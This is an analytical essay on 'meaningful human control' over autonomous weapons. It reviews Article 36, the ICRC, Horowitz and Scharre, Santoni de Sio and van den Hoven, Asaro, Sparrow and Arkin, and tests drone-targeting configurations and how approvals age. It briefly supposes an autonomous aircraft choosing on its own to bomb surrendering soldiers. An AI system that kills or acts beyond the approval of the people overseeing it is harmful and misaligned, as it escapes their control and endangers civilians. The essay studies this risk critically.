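The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a Ministry of Defence paper on unmanned aircraft. The ministry had imagined a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step".

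Article 36 replied that people must control each individual attack, and set three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the area, why an object was flagged as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group expected that someone would always set the mission's parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, but said this alone was clearly not enough. In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) also listed timely human judgement and the potential to intervene in time.

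People who agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" may still mean different things by it. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that the object of control could be the weapon, its critical functions or individual attacks. A commander who can switch a drone off controls the weapon, but may not know which lorry it will hit next.

The ICRC puts more weight on limiting the weapons. It says states should ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it asks for limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and for supervision that allows people to intervene. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the ICRC is concerned about unpredictable effects because they make it hard to comply with the rules protecting civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike,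 or when and where. The ICRC's limits serve the same purpose as Article 36's requirement for information, because a commander can know far more about one square kilometre for ten minutes than about a province for a week.

Even if the standard of meaningful human control created no new legal duty, it would specify for engineers what crews need to fulfil their existing duties. Some lawyers doubt that the standard adds anything. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* objects, correctly, that the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects. But a legal duty to verify targets is of little use to a crew whose screen shows only symbols.

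### How much a person must know

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that included Article 36's staff, called for a much stricter standard in 2014. It wanted the commander to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack rapidly.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard. Soldiers have fired at places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not call back a stone once they had slung it. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition that rules out most past warfare cannot show what is new about autonomy. They propose three requirements instead: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know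 enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively.

Under these requirements, a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range is in control, even though all the information about the target comes from sensors and computers. The crew of a ship whose defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically is also in control, because the crew sets the rules, switches the system on and can switch it off. At least 30 countries had such systems in 2015.

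The historical argument is a good answer to the demand for full awareness, which nobody could satisfy, but a weaker answer to the demand for a way to abort. Not much can change in the few seconds a stone is in the air, while a drone can search for a target for a day and a half after a commander's last order.

### Responding to reasons, and answering for the result

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), proposes an account of what makes control meaningful. It starts from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions, which holds that people control what they do if the process that leads to the action responds to reasons and is their own. A person under a powerful drug may act without regard to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts on somebody else's reasons, so neither is in control.

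The theory sets two conditions for a weapon. The first, called "tracking" (unrelated to the tracks on a crew's map), is that the whole system, people and software together, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Meeting this condition depends on how the system would behave if the situation were different. If there were children beside the lorry, the system would have to register them and change its behaviour, and if there were none, it would have to register that too.

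One successful attack on an empty road is therefore little evidence of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The networks in Shaya's tests, which recognised vehicles partly by the ground around them, have the same fault.

The relevant reasons may be a designer's or a lawmaker's rather than the operator's, and they may be bad reasons. If a commander intentionally carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he or she knows cannot comply with the law, the attack is under human control, and the commander is guilty of it.

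The other condition, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. The person can have this understanding before the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

The same person must understand both the software's limits and their own responsibility for its use. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know the limits but regard the software's use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software. As a result, nobody is in control, even though nobody intends any misuse. Frequent software updates make this gap more likely. If a supplier changes a drone's detector every few days, the weaknesses a commander learned about in training may be those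 of a version no longer in use.

The philosopher Peter Asaro says that someone must decide just before each attack. Roorda thinks that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can remain in control even if nobody takes part in the final stage. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough, since a commander would have to judge everything from the software's resistance to tampering to the training of its operators. They conclude that, with current technology, a weapon that starts attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings is not under meaningful human control. They leave open that future weapons could be, if people restrict them to the right kind of operation.

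### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, thinks the debate focuses too much on the person who fires. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that gives her own view and not the organisation's, she describes a routine attack on a military compound by a piloted F-16 at night, with rain and cloud hiding the ground. Before take-off, staff at headquarters approve the target and estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

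Ekelhof acknowledges that it is debatable whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control, even though the pilot is on board the aircraft and the weapon is in ordinary use. She concludes that control lies with many people, including those who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons. The useful question is then whether the organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. Her research included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a later article, develops the same argument.

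Ekelhof is right about how armed forces work, and her account explains why a pilot who sees nothing can take part in a well-controlled attack. But the compound in her example does not move, so headquarters staff could study it in advance and know what the pilot did not. Nobody at headquarters has studied a lorry that turns up in the tenth hour of a flight. She points out that pilots in such unplanned attacks have a different role in keeping the attack lawful. If software takes over that role, the organisation has to make sure that someone has looked at the lorry and knows what the pilot would have known, however many people share the work.

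### A working test

Together, these sources support a test with five parts:

- Knowledge: someone knows what the weapon will attack and what is around it, well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Time: that person has long enough to make the judgement, including time to ask for another look.
- Power to stop: someone can call the attack off if the situation changes, and will find out that it has changed.
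- Predictable effects: the people using the weapon know what it will do, including in bad weather, against decoys and without a link.
- An answerable person: someone identifiable is responsible for the attack and understood it well enough for this to be fair.

In line with Ekelhof's account, different people may supply different parts of meaningful human control. A lawyer can assess the law and an analyst can recognise launch tubes, as long as their findings reach whoever approves the attack. But one part cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, a crew that can abort an attack but cannot see the street has no way of knowing when to abort.

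The strict and permissive readings of meaningful human control differ mainly on when people must judge an attack. On the strict reading, which follows Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, they must judge each attack separately, with up-to-date knowledge and the ability to stop it. On the permissive reading, which follows Horowitz and Scharre and, in part, Roorda, they can make the judgement in advance and use weapons they cannot recall, if they know enough to foresee what will happen. On both readings, pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not enough.

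### Six ways to divide the work

The table shows how both readings apply to six configurations of a drone like the one following the lorry. It also lists the class each configuration would probably fall into under the American definitions.

| Configuration | US class | Meaningful control on the strict reading? | On the permissive reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software only flies the aircraft | none, as flying is not targeting | yes | yes |
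| 2. Software marks candidates and the crew judges each one | semi-autonomous | yes, if the crew sees the images | yes, if the crew can check the labels |
| 3. Software recommends attacks and the crew approves them in seconds | semi-autonomous | no, unless the crew already knew the target | only if the crew is well informed |
| 4. The crew approves one vehicle, the link fails and the aircraft completes the attack | semi-autonomous | no | yes, while the approval is fresh and the aircraft keeps the vehicle in view |
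| 5. The crew approves a target profile, area and period, and the aircraft chooses | autonomous | no | only for distinctive military objects away from civilians |
| 6. The aircraft attacks unless someone vetoes it | operator-supervised autonomous | no | for defence against missiles, but rarely for a drone looking for targets |

#### Software only flies the aircraft

Automatic flight does not impair the crew's judgement about targets and may improve it, since a pilot who does not have to keep the aircraft level can watch the street. But if the software also decides where to fly to look, as Smart Sensor's makers intend, it affects that judgement by influencing which vehicles the crew sees.

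#### Software marks candidates and the crew judges each one

Whether the crew has meaningful control here depends on what it receives. If the software draws a box around the lorry in live video, the crew can see the launch tubes or drainpipes, look at the rest of the street, ask for another angle and reject the target. If the link carries only a symbol marked "launcher, 84%", the crew can't check the identification from what it is sent, and the arrangement fails the strict reading. It also fails the permissive reading unless the crew has another source of information, such as a report from soldiers nearby.

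The crew also has to be free to choose a target that the software did not mark, or no target at all, because otherwise the software's list limits the decision.

#### The crew approves recommendations in seconds

A few seconds can be enough to approve an attack when the approval completes a judgement the crew has formed over a much longer time. A crew that has watched men load rockets onto a lorry for two hours, and has already discussed the attack with a commander, needs only a moment to agree that the road is now clear.

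The same few seconds are far too short to assess an unfamiliar lorry. Suppose the recommendation comes with a photograph that takes four seconds to arrive, and the software withdraws the recommendation after ten. In the remaining six seconds, a trained person can see something long on the back, but cannot compare it with earlier footage, ask for a side view or call anyone. On the strict reading, this person has no time to deliberate. On the permissive reading, the approval could count as meaningful human control only if other information made up for the lack of time.

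According to Horowitz and Scharre, control depends on using knowledge beyond the sensor data, about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, so their fighter pilot isn't a clear counterexample even though he also decides in seconds. The pilot may also have to shoot before the enemy does, and there are fewer bystanders in the sky than in a street. A lorry seldom threatens a drone at 6,000 metres, and the drone can usually circle and wait, though not when a launcher is about to fire on a town. Otherwise, if the crew has only ten seconds, that may be because the software makes more recommendations than the crew can examine, and the force can reduce their number.

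Crews may also approve recommendations too readily even when they have time, which depends on how well people supervise automation.

#### The link fails after the crew approves one vehicle

Under American definitions, this attack remains semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed so that, without communications, they would not attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. This implies that they could finish an attack on a target the operator had selected. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement, but its definitions have much the same effect, because a drone that chose new targets after losing its link would be an autonomous weapon.

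The timing of a link failure matters a great deal. If the link fails when the missile is twenty seconds from impact, the situation resembles that of any missile crews cannot recall after firing. Horowitz and Scharre count such weapons as controlled, since trained crews know how they behave. If the missile is laser-guided, the aircraft would have to keep the laser on the lorry by itself, because the sensor operator no longer could.

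If the link fails before release, the aircraft can still hold fire. The strict reading requires this, because nobody can see a child run into the road or stop the attack. The permissive reading allows the attack to continue if the crew has just judged the lorry and its surroundings, the aircraft has not lost sight of the lorry, and the crew can predict where the missile will hit. This is reasonable for a lorry on an empty desert road but hard to defend in a village, where the decision depended on there being no bystanders at one particular moment.

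Software could reduce the risk by cancelling attacks that people have approved, for example whenever it detects a person within 50 metres of the lorry. A false alarm would result only in a missed opportunity to attack. This is a safer use of onboard autonomy than letting software start attacks, but it does not fully replace a crew, because the software will cancel only for reasons that engineers foresaw, and it may fail to detect people under an awning.

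#### The aircraft chooses within an approved profile, area and period

The commander now approves a description, such as a vehicle of a certain length with tubes on the back, and the aircraft applies it to whatever it encounters, so nobody decides whether to attack an individual lorry. This is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the one Human Rights Watch (2026) used in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots.

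Article 36 holds that setting a mission's parameters is not enough for meaningful human control. It accepts that a single attack may involve several objects, but not that a weapon may make several attacks that each require separate consideration of the target, context and likely effects. On the strict reading, the configuration therefore does not provide meaningful human control.

Supporters of autonomous weapons place the human judgement earlier. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, published an argument for emphasising people's accountable role in authorising force before a weapon is deployed. This is persuasive when the commander can foresee nearly everything the weapon will meet. If the target profile describes a class of warship that only the enemy operates, and the weapon is active for an hour over a stretch of sea without civilian shipping, the commander has a good idea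 of what it will attack and what will happen around it. Such a commander may know more about the attack than a crew member who has ten seconds to approve an attack on an unfamiliar lorry, although the American definitions put the warship attack in the more autonomous class.

The argument fails on knowledge and predictability for lorries in an inhabited district. The profile does not describe who is using the vehicle, who is beside it or what an attack would achieve. Article 36 pointed out that even the British ministry, whose paper was optimistic about autonomy against distinctive targets in uncluttered surroundings, expected such autonomy to be of little help to aircraft on "long endurance missions" over cluttered towns and coasts.

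#### The aircraft attacks unless someone vetoes it

A supervisor's veto can stop each attack, so it appears to give people more control than letting the aircraft choose freely. It fails the strict reading of meaningful human control because no person acts to start the attack. It meets the permissive reading only if the supervisor can really use it.

In the earlier example, one pilot supervises four aircraft, each of which needs attention 15% of the time. When one of them announces an attack, the chance that at least one of the other three also needs attention is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. The supervisor then has to notice the announcement, leave the other task, understand the scene and send the veto over a link that may take a second or more. If the picture freezes during the countdown and no veto arrives, the attack goes ahead. A designer could make the aircraft hold fire whenever the link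 fails, but it would still attack if the supervisor missed the announcement while looking at another screen, because the aircraft cannot detect where the supervisor is looking.

If the countdown for vetoing an attack is long enough for someone to make a real judgement, it is usually also long enough to ask for approval, and a system that needs approval does less harm when nobody answers. Defence against incoming missiles is different because several may arrive within seconds, and waiting for approval each time could get everyone on the ship killed. Mistakes there are less likely to hit civilians but can still be deadly. Horowitz and Scharre note that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War in 2003, killing their pilots. There is rarely a comparable reason for a drone searching for lorries to attack before anyone answers.

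### How approvals age

The permissive reading relies on earlier judgements, and a drone that stays airborne for 40 hours can act on one long after it was made. Suppose that at ten in the evening, while the street is empty, a crew approves an attack on a lorry with a launcher on the back, parked in a yard, and the link then fails. The drone could still carry out the attack hours later, when there may be people in the street.

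One minute after the approval, the lorry almost certainly still carries the launcher, but the information about bystanders is already less reliable, since a child running at three metres per second covers 180 metres in that time. By eight in the morning, the approval is ten hours old. Fighters may have unloaded the launcher overnight, a shopkeeper may have borrowed the lorry, and children may be walking to school. A ceasefire may have begun without the aircraft receiving notice of it. Most of the reasons for the approval may no longer hold, even though its wording is unchanged.

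A rough calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the lorry is driving around and goes out of sight six times an hour, and the software finds the right vehicle again 95% of the time. Suppose also that events that would make the crew change its mind happen at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one has happened after *t* hours is then 1 − exp(−*t*/5). The example for an approved profile is the earlier software, which flags about 100 civilian and 19 military vehicles a day.

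| | Approval one minute old | Approval ten hours old |
|---|---|---|
| Approved vehicle: chance that the aircraft is still following the right one | over 99% | 5% |
| Approved vehicle: chance that something decisive has changed | 0.3% | 86% |
| Approved profile: civilian vehicles that have matched it so far | 0.07 | 42 |
| Approved profile: military vehicles that have matched it so far | 0.01 | 8 |

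The rates are invented and would vary greatly between places, but the pattern does not depend on them. As an approval for one vehicle ages, the aircraft becomes less likely to be attacking the right thing for the right reasons. When the crew has approved a profile instead, the number of attacks that follow from that single decision also grows. A limit of one attack would prevent 49 of the 50 attacks, but the aircraft would attack the first vehicle to match, which would be civilian about 84% of the time.

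Profiles also become outdated when the traffic changes, for example on a market morning. Limiting the area doesn't prevent this, because the new traffic is inside it.

Information about military objects at sea goes out of date more slowly. After ten hours, a warship still belongs to the same navy, and an empty stretch of sea may still be empty. But the ship could have surrendered or stopped to pick up survivors. At 30 knots it could also be 550 kilometres away, so the aircraft might encounter a different ship. Under the permissive reading, the period can be longer at sea than over a town, but not unlimited.

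Formations of ground forces can change much faster. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for the result.

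The US Department of Defense's directive partly answers this question. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise to end the attack or get new input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot get new input, so it must end the attack. But the directive sets no maximum duration, so a commander who intended the attack to remain open all night could satisfy it with a ten-hour approval.

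The age of an approval should be counted from the latest information behind it, not from when it was given. A commander who approves an attack on a lorry at 8 a.m., based on a photograph taken at 10 p.m. the night before, has given an approval that is already ten hours old. If the aircraft can still send one new photograph, the commander can renew the approval in less than a minute, provided the photograph shows the lorry's surroundings as well as the lorry.

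A time limit alone is also too crude, because a village street can change within a minute. A better approval would lapse as soon as the aircraft loses sight of the vehicle, the vehicle leaves the agreed area, people appear near it, or the time runs out. For the lorry in the yard, the approval would probably last only minutes, even though the aircraft has enough fuel to stay until the following evening.

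## Arguments for and against keeping lethal decisions with humans

If an approval lapses after a few minutes, a drone without a link will let some lawful targets escape. Whether a force should accept that loss depends on why a person should make the decision. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that the law requires human judgement, that someone must be accountable for the deaths, that killing by machine offends human dignity, and that software may do things nobody foresaw. Supporters reply that software could obey the law more reliably than soldiers do, and that a force which waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Several of these arguments apply differently to a drone that can circle for hours with its crew in no danger.

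### Legal judgement

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, derives a duty to keep people in the decision from the law itself:

1. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.
2. Applying these rules takes interpretation, because the answer depends on people's intentions and on values that nobody has fixed in advance.
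3. The law gives this task to people. A commander may pass it to another responsible person and supervise that person, but may not pass it to a machine, which cannot bear responsibility.
4. A person must therefore make an informed decision before each use of lethal force.

To illustrate premise 2, Asaro uses the Red Cross guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Their act must be likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to support one side against the other. From 6,000 metres, a man shooting at looters outside his shop may look exactly like a fighter, but his act fails the third test. Asaro contrasts such rules with those of chess, which a computer can apply without interpretation.

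Proportionality is even harder to judge. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pointed out in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a target's value changes constantly.

Opponents mostly attack premise 3. They agree that people must judge, but argue that a commander could do so beforehand rather than at the time of each attack, by sending the weapon only where there are no civilians or by setting the most civilian harm he or she would accept for each type of target. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accuses Human Rights Watch of blurring the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. On that view, a weapon that cannot judge proportionality may still be lawful where no civilians are at risk. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*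 adds that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of attack. Honestly mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one does not by itself break that rule.

The ICRC replies that the rules presuppose human judgement about the specific context, and that the people who plan and carry out attacks remain accountable for it. A commander can make that judgement in advance only as far as the context is foreseeable. A ceiling of two civilian deaths per launcher would be far too high for an empty launcher, and perhaps too low for one about to fire on a crowded town. The duty to call off an attack also continues after the ceiling is set, so someone has to notice when the facts change. Asaro's argument is therefore strong when the target is a lorry in an inhabited district, but weak when it is a warship on an empty sea.

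Asaro goes further and argues that software should not start an attack without human review, even if it is measurably better than people. He compares the decision to a trial, where due process includes the right to ask whether a rule fits the case. He thinks replacing judges with a computer would destroy that right. The comparison is imperfect because nobody a Reaper attacks gets a hearing, and soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong. But a crew can at least ask whether an attack the rules permit makes sense, and refuse to carry it out.

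### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He asks whom a court should try:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers cannot, if the system learns from experience and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
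3. The commanding officer cannot, if the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible means being able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Premise 1 rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for a death, we treat the dead person like vermin. Relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why the person was killed. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to take the blame.

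The usual objection to premise 3 is that the officer knew the weapon might go wrong and used it anyway. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which he compares to artillery whose shells sometimes land off target. He rejects it for a machine that makes its own choices, because the officer would be punished for decisions he or she did not control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Consent makes the punishment less unfair to the officer but does little for the relatives. If the general who accepted responsibility knows nothing about the software, the relatives learn who is responsible but get no explanation of what happened.

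Today's recognition software can mistake drainpipes for launch tubes and has no reasons of its own, so it is far from the machine Sparrow imagined. A commander who lets it attack freely, knowing that five in six of its alarms are wrong, is simply reckless, and there is no gap in responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when errors are rare. The supplier may have disclosed the known limits, the testers may have followed accepted methods and the commander may have relied on both, yet a fault that none of them could reasonably have found may still kill a family. Such accidents happen with other weapons too, which is one reason to doubt that autonomy creates a wholly new problem. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects Sparrow's argument, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

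The practical version of the argument is more convincing. Heyns notes that the law traditionally holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did nothing. He says it is unclear whether commanders would understand an autonomous weapon's complex programming well enough to be criminally liable. He suggests that states could assign responsibility before using such a weapon, make it record what it does, and review the footage after every lethal use. Drones already record video, so recording and review would be easier for a Reaper than for an infantry patrol.

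Leaving the final decision to a person does not settle who is responsible for it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who sees only moving icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if a label is wrong. A drone crew that receives symbols without images is in the same position.

### Dignity

Asaro and Heyns also object to killing by machine for a reason that has nothing to do with accuracy. Heyns considers it overriding, because if it is right, no level of technical competence can justify these weapons. Put together, their argument is:

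1. Everyone has a worth that must count in a decision to kill them, and this includes enemy fighters.
2. For it to count, someone must deliberate about the killing and take on the moral cost of each life.
3. Machines cannot do this, because they have neither morality nor mortality.
4. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide to kill, however few mistakes it makes.

Human Rights Watch says that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life because they are not living beings. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls the demand to ban autonomous weapons on these grounds "Prohibitionism", but leaves open whether some of them could show people basic respect.

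Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls this difference illusory. The objection challenges premise 2. Bombs do not deliberate either, and gunners who fire at a map reference 20 km away do not think about each man there. If premise 2 requires them to, it rules out most artillery. If it requires only that somebody decided to attack, the commander who launched the autonomous drone has met that requirement.

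Defenders can answer that the artillery officer's decision is more specific. The officer decides to attack the people at one place now, whereas a commander who approves a target profile decides that anyone who later matches it may die. Heyns says that similar reasoning contributed to the ban on landmines, whose victims are also determined by later events. This answer is consistent, but it makes the difference one of degree rather than principle. Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons, advises fellow critics not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise it.

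The argument also gives little support to hurried human decisions. A crew member who approves a symbol on a map in six seconds has little time to consider the driver's life, so in this respect the approval is not much better than a decision by the software.

### Predictability and escalation

An argument about large numbers of weapons draws on Heyns, Asaro and the ICRC:

1. Users must be able to direct a weapon at lawful targets and limit its effects.
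2. Nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do in chaotic surroundings, especially when it meets the enemy's autonomous systems.
3. Such weapons can start attacks that political and military leaders have not approved, and copies of the same software share the same faults.
4. Using many of them therefore risks a series of unlawful attacks, or fighting that no government chose.

The ICRC is particularly concerned about opaque systems, including those in which machine learning changes the software after activation. It says such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere.

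Shared faults can be dangerous even when errors are rare. Suppose 50 crews each have a 1% chance of wrongly attacking a certain kind of vehicle on a given day, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of five or more wrong attacks that day is about one in 7,000. Now suppose 50 aircraft run the same program, and on 1% of days conditions trigger a fault that makes all of them attack wrongly. The average is half a wrong attack a day in both cases, but the aircraft have a one in 100 chance of making 50 wrong attacks on the same day. The other side could easily mistake that for a deliberate campaign. Real crews fall between these two cases because they share orders, training and bad intelligence.

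Asaro compares the risk of escalation to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly lists failures that cascade at machine speed among the military concerns about these weapons. The crash shows that automated systems can amplify each other's reactions, but it gives little indication of how often armed systems would do so.

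One natural objection to premise 2 is that engineers can stop the software from changing after take-off, test it thoroughly and confine it to a small area. People are unpredictable too, and a government that loses an uncrewed aircraft has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot. These are good arguments about a force's own weapons, but testers cannot try those weapons against the enemy's software, which is secret and may have changed recently. Limiting the number of attacks is more dependable than predicting how the software will behave. If each of the 50 aircraft may attack once, a shared fault can cause 50 wrong attacks, but it can cause only one if the others must wait until a person has seen the result of the first attack.

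Heyns also worries that states will go to war more readily when they risk no soldiers, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. This is mainly an argument about drones in general, because a Reaper's crew is already out of danger and automating the aircraft's decisions would not make the crew any safer.

### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks that the critics expect too much of soldiers. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues roughly as follows:

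1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, especially when they are angry or have lost a comrade.
2. A machine need not protect itself or feel fear and anger, and it can combine more information faster than a person.
3. Engineers can build the legal limits into its software.
4. Such a machine could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, so it is worth developing.

For premise 1, he cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely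 to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

Under premise 2, Arkin points out that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure, because its commander can accept losing it. Heyns, though a critic, grants that a robot could approach an unknown person and shoot only if that person shot first. A robot would also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this probably contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

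The Iraq figures are weak evidence about drone crews because they come from troops who were in danger. Asaro observes that remote control already removes much of the fear. Arkin also quotes research on "numbed killing", in which distance makes it easier to forget that the targets are people. This partly answers the objection, but he gives no figures comparing drone crews with other soldiers. For drone crews, false expectations matter more than fear, as in the mistake over water containers before the 2021 Kabul strike. Software can make the same kind of error if its designers let an early label influence how it classifies later images.

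Premise 3 is the least secure, as Arkin admits. His proposed "ethical governor" would block any attack that the software found unlawful, but he lists translating law into code, recognizing combatants and assigning responsibility among the "daunting problems" still to solve. He claims only that such a system would commit fewer violations than people do.

Asaro's best reply is to accept all of this but dispute the step to premise 4. If software is better than people at recognising civilians, it can advise the crew without having the power to attack. The governor could also block attacks that a crew has ordered. If an attack requires approval from both the crew and the software, adding the crew can only reduce the number of wrongful attacks among those the software would have made, though the crew will also wrongly reject some lawful ones. Arkin's argument therefore supports giving software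 a veto more clearly than it supports removing the crew's. To justify removing the crew's veto, a supporter has to show that the lawful attacks it prevents matter enough, usually by appealing to speed or jamming.

Heyns adds that soldiers sometimes go beyond what the law requires by sparing enemies they could lawfully kill. Arkin cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned these figures. If they are even roughly right, the reluctance to fire that Arkin lists as a failing in soldiers also helps limit killing in war.

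### Speed, jamming and competition

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but his 2007 paper also explains clearly why armed forces will want them:

1. In some kinds of combat, especially in the air, there will often be less time to decide than a person needs.
2. The ground link is a weak point that an enemy will attack early, and losing it could disable a whole fleet.
3. Weapons that need human approval will be at a disadvantage against weapons that do not.
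4. Once one state has weapons that need no approval, the others will have a powerful incentive to acquire them.

Premise 3 is too general. A delay of 30 seconds could lose a dogfight, but it makes little difference when a drone with ten hours of fuel left is following a lorry. How much a force loses by waiting also depends on how reliable the software's alarms are. With the earlier example's detector, a drone over ordinary traffic would attack about five civilian vehicles for every military one, so a force that forbids such attacks gives up little of value. On a road where a fifth of the vehicles are military, 96% of the alarms are right and the force gives up a great deal. A force therefore loses most through restraint near the front line, where there may be few civilians and the objections from legal judgement are also weaker.

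Supporters can reply that a major war would be decided on the front lines, and that a state that held back alone could lose it. This is a serious moral argument as well as a military one, because defeat may leave a population at the mercy of an invader. But premise 4 can equally support a treaty, since each state would lose less by holding back if its rivals did too. Asaro rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable, and notes that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made those weapons harder to produce profitably and to use without consequences, though they did not eliminate them.

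Checking that other states comply with a treaty would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it waits for human approval before attacking, and a software update could change that overnight. Some major military powers are also unwilling to negotiate. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations in October 2026, while 163 voted for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). A state that fears these powers cannot count on a treaty to restrain them soon.

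### A drone that can wait, and one that cannot

When the link is working, the need for speed gives a Reaper crew little reason to let the drone decide whether to attack a lorry. Even when a launcher is preparing to fire on a town, a crew that has been watching it can use the time before it is ready to make the decision themselves.

The case for letting a drone decide to attack is stronger when it is hunting mobile air defences. Their operators may switch on a radar for a minute or two and then drive away, and the drone cannot safely circle within range of their missiles. Still, if a radar transmits for 90 seconds, the drone might need only five to send its pulse pattern and one photograph, leaving a commander over a minute to decide. Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy than lack of time, since an enemy is likely to protect its defences with jammers as well as missiles, and these could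 block the drone's link to the commander. If piloted aircraft are following the drone, their crews' lives may also be at stake.

The radar's pulse pattern does not show who is near the radar, and an enemy could place a cheap transmitter that imitates it beside a hospital. If the drone cannot get human approval, its commander can at best limit it in advance to a small area that someone has recently checked for civilians.

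Self-defence is a weaker argument for lethal autonomy than it first seems. Suppose an air-defence battery 20 km away fires a missile that averages 800 metres per second. The missile arrives in 25 seconds, so a crew that needs ten seconds to understand the warning has little time to respond. The drone should therefore be able to turn, release decoys or jam the missile's seeker without the crew's approval, since none of these actions is a decision to kill. If the drone fired back, a missile averaging 400 metres per second would take 50 seconds to reach the battery, 25 seconds too late to save the drone.

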